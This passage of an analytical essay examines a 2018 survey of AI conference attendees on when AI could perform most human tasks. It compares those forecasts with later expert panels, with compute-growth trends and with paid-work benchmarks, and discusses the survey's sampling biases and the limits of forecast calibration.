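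Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them. Respondents already expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Even so, their view of AI as a whole changed more than their task forecasts would suggest.

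The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts from the eighth round of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The panel's experts are a broader group than the AI researchers in the earlier surveys.

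The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happened.

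The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel will reach agreement before 2100 and, assuming it does, a year of 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047. Because of the 20% chance of no agreement, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (80% of 62.5% is 50%). The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall probability reaches 50% around 2057.

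The panel and the 2018 respondents, who gave 2043 for 90% of human tasks, were judging different criteria, so comparing their forecasts doesn't show that experts have become more cautious. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to meet, but it also requires the system to outperform very good professionals in every relevant occupation. The system must be on sale at a limited price, and a majority of the panel must agree that it qualifies. The 2018 respondents had to judge only whether AI could feasibly do the tasks at a typical human level.

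Surveys that repeat the same question are better evidence of change. Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for a 50% chance of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers moved 14 years earlier, from 2061 to 2047, with almost all of the change after the summer of 2022. Under the fixed-probability framing, which the 2018 survey used, the date moved a similar amount, from 2054 to 2040. The 2018 survey therefore took place during a period of stable expectations that lasted about four more years.

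The Forecasting Research Institute has also repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists used a scale that puts electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06. In the spring 2026 round, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would reach Level 9 or 10 by 2040. Those levels are close to Karnofsky's original idea of transformative AI.

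## How far can the forecasts be trusted?

### Who answered

The 2018 respondents were a less select group than those in most other large surveys, because they were recruited as attendees of leading AI conferences rather than as published authors. Attending mostly takes a ticket, while publishing requires getting a paper past reviewers. Seven of the 164 people who finished the questionnaire had jobs in fields such as sales, human resources and journalism. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee classed them as non-experts and left them out of the regressions, which therefore cover 157 people. Seven people can't have moved the medians much, and Zhang and colleagues got a similar date for a similar target from published authors alone.

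Non-response is harder to dismiss as a source of bias. The researchers asked randomly chosen attendees to take part and emailed a link to the 406 who agreed, but 242 of them did not finish the survey. The paper does not give the number who refused when first asked. People who like to speculate about the future of AI were probably more willing to take part, and they may expect transformative AI sooner, although sceptics who are tired of hype also had a reason to answer.

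Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee used bootstrapping to put 95% confidence intervals around the group forecasts. This method draws a new set of respondents at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the forecast. They repeated this 10,000 times. The spread of the results indicates how much the forecast depends on which willing attendees happened to answer. It doesn't reflect the views of people who declined or measure whether the forecast is right.

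Over a quarter of the complete answers came from the HLAI conference, which combined the annual AGI conference with meetings on brain-inspired architectures and on neural networks that reason with symbols. Its attendees expected most of the scenarios in about half the time other respondents did. They may have been better informed, since someone who works on general systems has had reason to think about what 90% of human tasks would require, while a specialist in image recognition may not have considered the question before the survey.

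But people who already expect human-level AI soon also have the most reason to attend a week-long conference on it in Prague, and some of them depend on that expectation for funding. The survey results can't show which explanation is right. It is also too early to judge by events, because the HLAI attendees' median date for a 50% chance that AI can do 90% of tasks is 2033. The pooled median doesn't describe any particular population, because the share of HLAI answers in it reflects where the researchers recruited, not the make-up of the field.

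### What the questions left open

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee refined their questions in interviews with machine learning experts, but the lack of a list of human tasks remained a problem, especially for the 99% threshold. If such a list had 20,000 tasks, AI that could do 99% of them would leave 200. People would still have a great deal of essential work if those 200 included surgery, childcare and judging criminal trials, but hardly anyone would notice them if they were obscure crafts. Without a list, nobody could verify that AI had reached 99% either.

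Unlike those of AI Impacts (2022), the questions also set no limit on cost, so a system that spends a million dollars of computing on a tax return could count. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee also did not say how close to existing a system had to be to count as feasible. The 2016 survey's questions about individual milestones defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it within a year if it chose to, a rule Grace (2020) reproduces in *Atari early*.

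The questions appeared in ascending order, with the narrow and broad versions of each percentage on the same page, and this may also have affected the forecast dates. Randomizing the order would have shown how much of the gap between scenarios came from this.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee defend their approach by arguing that nearer scenarios take less imagination to forecast. The narrow ranges for the nearest scenario give this some support, but forecasts of nearer events almost always span fewer years. The comparison between scenarios changes when each range is measured relative to how far away the scenario is.

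| Scenario | Median answer for 10% | Median answer for 90% | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems, 50% | 5 years | 28.5 years | 23.5 years | 5.7 |
| Narrow systems, 90% | 10 years | 50 years | 40 years | 5.0 |
| Broadly capable system, 90% | 15 years | 60 years | 45 years | 4.0 |
| Narrow systems, 99% | 25 years | 99 years | 74 years | 4.0 |
| Broadly capable system, 99% | 30 years | 100 years | 70 years | 3.3 |

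The nearest scenario, in which AI can do 50% of tasks, has the widest range of forecasts relative to how far away it is. A planner may still care more about the range in years, but these answers give little support to the idea that respondents found this scenario easier to judge. Their estimates of what AI could do in 2018 also varied hugely, which is stronger evidence against that idea because the question required no foresight.

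### The calibration questions

Enough time has passed to check the near-term events in the calibration questions. Two of the questions were whether level 4 self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2019 and whether level 5 cars would be available by the end of 2021. A level 4 car drives without human help within a limited area or set of conditions, and a level 5 car can do so wherever a person could.

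The level 4 outcome depends on what "available" means. In late 2019 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was giving a small group of riders near Phoenix trips with nobody at the wheel. It opened that service to the general public in October 2020. The level 5 outcome is clear because no company had such a car by the end of 2021.

Respondents in Stockholm also estimated the chance that OpenAI's system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. The system lost to professionals at the game's world championship in August 2018 and beat the reigning champions, OG, in April 2019, so whether the event happened in time depends on the deadline. The 2018 championship took place during the HLAI conference in Prague, which is presumably why attendees there got a different question, about whether deepfakes would affect the coming American elections. No deepfake is known to have influenced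 the midterms of November 2018.

The remaining question concerned what the preprint calls "the quality of DeepMind's milestones". Without its exact wording, nobody can say what happened.

The preprint doesn't give the respondents' probabilities, so outsiders can't score them. We would also learn little from the scores, because it takes dozens of questions to find out whether a person's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. For the HLAI attendees, only two of the four outcomes are clear, and both are "no". Someone who answered 0% to everything would have a perfect record on those two, yet the naïve calibration treated such respondents as poor forecasters.

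### The forecast about computing power

Respondents gave a better than 75% chance that the trend in OpenAI's chart would last another ten years. At one doubling every 3.5 months, that means about 34 doublings, so the total growth would be

$$2^{120/3.5}\approx 2.1\times10^{10},$$

or about 21 billion. (Rounding the trend down to tenfold a year gives ten billion.)

Growth since then has been fast but far slower than this. Using data up to May 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that computation for the largest models had grown about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The table applies each rate to the whole period from the summer of 2018.

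| Trend | Growth per year | After 8 years (2026) | After 10 years (2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chart | 10.8-fold | 180 million-fold | 21 billion-fold |
| Largest models after 2018 | 4.2-fold | 97,000-fold | 1.7 million-fold |
| Language models since 2020 | 5-fold | 390,000-fold | 9.8 million-fold |

Even at the fivefold rate, computation in 2026 is several hundred times lower than it would be on the old trend. To rejoin that trend by 2028, developers would have to multiply their largest training runs more than 200-fold in each of the next two years.

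The training compute of the largest individual models has also grown more slowly than the 2018 trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about $3\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took $5\times10^{26}$. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in July 2026. Its compute was about 1,700 times that of GPT-3, while the 2018 trend would have produced an increase of almost 200,000 times over the same five years.

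The respondents made their forecasts at an unlucky time. Epoch AI places the slowdown at around 2018, though it could have come as early as late 2016 or as late as mid-2019. Part of the chart's steepness came from DeepMind's Go-playing systems, which used most of their computation on simulated games. Epoch AI excludes two of them, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, as outliers because they make earlier growth look faster and later growth look slower. It also tentatively suggests that researchers before 2018 were catching up with existing hardware. After that, bigger training runs required large dedicated clusters.

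As a forecast of the growth rate on the chart, the 75% forecast was wrong by a wide margin, though one outcome can't refute it. Anyone who meant only that computation would keep growing exponentially was right. Growth could slow further, because about a third of the increase since 2018 came from longer training runs. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which making them longer would no longer make economic sense, though developers could use more chips instead.

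The failure of the computing forecasts doesn't carry over directly to the forecasts about human tasks, because AI has improved a great deal on much less computation than the respondents expected. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was the better model. Epoch AI attributes this to more work on post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial pass through a huge body of text. However, the 2020 journal article's argument that extreme labor-displacing AI was plausible within the decade relied on the computing forecasts, which turned out to be wrong.

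### How much paid work can AI do?

The median respondent expected AI to be able to do 40% of human tasks by 2023 and 60% by 2028. Nobody has measured the share of all human tasks that AI can do. Two benchmarks from 2025 come closer than most because they use real paid work, and their results are very different.

OpenAI's GDPval takes tasks from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy. Experts compare a model's work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, with an experienced professional's, without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released the benchmark in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under 48% of comparisons. GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, did so in about 12%. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported about 71% for GPT-5.2, and models have kept improving since.

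The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects.

The scores differ so much partly because the benchmarks use different units of work. A GDPval task is well specified and comes with background files. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, which can take days and involve many steps, and a single broken file can make a project fail. AI that does half of the steps in every project without finishing any can do half of the tasks by the 2018 survey's definition, but it would score zero on the Remote Labor Index.

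Neither score measures the share of human tasks a model can do. A model that wins 71% of comparisons may consistently do badly at the same few kinds of task, or do moderately well at all of them. Both benchmarks also leave out paid physical work, such as laying bricks, cutting hair and lifting patients.

The forecast that AI would be able to do 40% of human tasks by 2023 looks too high on any strict reading. The models of 2023 were no better than GPT-4o, which rarely matched professionals on office work, and robots could do few physical tasks. The forecast is easier to defend on a looser reading, in which drafting a routine letter or translating a menu counts as much as designing a bridge. The respondents may well have read the question loosely, since they thought AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018.

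The 60% forecast for 2028 is still unresolved, and the outcome could depend on physical work. If physical tasks make up 40% of the total and robots still can't do them, AI would have to do all the remaining tasks to reach 60%. If physical tasks make up only 20%, AI would have to do three quarters of the rest.

Employment figures can't show whether either forecast is right, because AI may be able to do work that employers still give to people. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours worked in Denmark, but AI could still be capable of many tasks. Falling employment is equally hard to interpret. People with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies in 2023 and about 7% by late 2025. Some of the panelists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think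 About the Future of AI Research* attributed the drop to AI, and others to the wider economy.

### How accurate have other AI forecasts been?

The longer-term forecasts will take decades to check, but shorter-term ones give some idea of how well people foresee progress in AI. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest.

| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
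|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year of rapid change. The same people predicted AI's effects on the world less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

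The forecasters were not typical, since half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. But those who expected it by then were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. This is a serious problem for the idea behind the calibration questions, because accuracy on near-term questions may not show whose forecast for 2068 to trust. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree by decades about transformative AI, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

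The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts was further off. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15. The jump was therefore smaller than it sounds, but it still matched the progress the median expert had expected over five years. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

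Experts do not always err in this direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared forecasts for 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers with events about six years later and judged them "just right" overall. Some milestones still came sooner than expected, such as mastering the standard set of Atari games, which Grace thought DeepMind had probably achieved by 2020. Shifting the 2018 dates earlier by a fixed amount would therefore be a mistake. All of these checks also concern particular achievements within a few years, while the 2018 scenarios concern most of the world's work over several decades.

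### Gruetzemacher's later work

Gruetzemacher soon came to think that surveys were not enough. In *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), he argued against presenting AI forecasts only as timelines and proposed combining expert judgment and statistical trends with maps of how one technology might lead to another. In his own mapping method, experts reduce a large map to between 6 and 30 scenarios and attach probabilities to them. He listed the resources and variety of experts it requires as drawbacks. In his thesis the next year, he concluded that forecasting complex future technologies calls for judgment, statistics and scenarios together.

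Gruetzemacher then led *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2020), a study of what AI forecasters should work on. Fifteen experts proposed questions and methods, and twelve of them rated the proposals for importance and feasibility. The question they rated highest on both counts was how best to validate forecasts. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues thought surveys were probably more useful for short- and medium-term questions than for long-term timelines, because the long-term targets are abstract and poorly defined. They had high-level machine intelligence in mind, but "99% of human tasks" has the same weakness.

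They found statistical methods more promising, with expert judgment as a supplement. Their best example comes from a 1995 textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly projected that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. They acknowledged that nobody had shown such extrapolation works for AI in general.

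The history of computing power supports their caution. Extending OpenAI's 2018 chart would have produced very wrong forecasts within a few years. Projecting fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 comes within a factor of about two of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, but Epoch AI chose that rate after seeing the later models. Using only data from before GPT-3, it would have had to choose between annual growth of 3.2-fold and 6.9-fold, and the resulting ten-year projections differ by a factor of more than 2,000.
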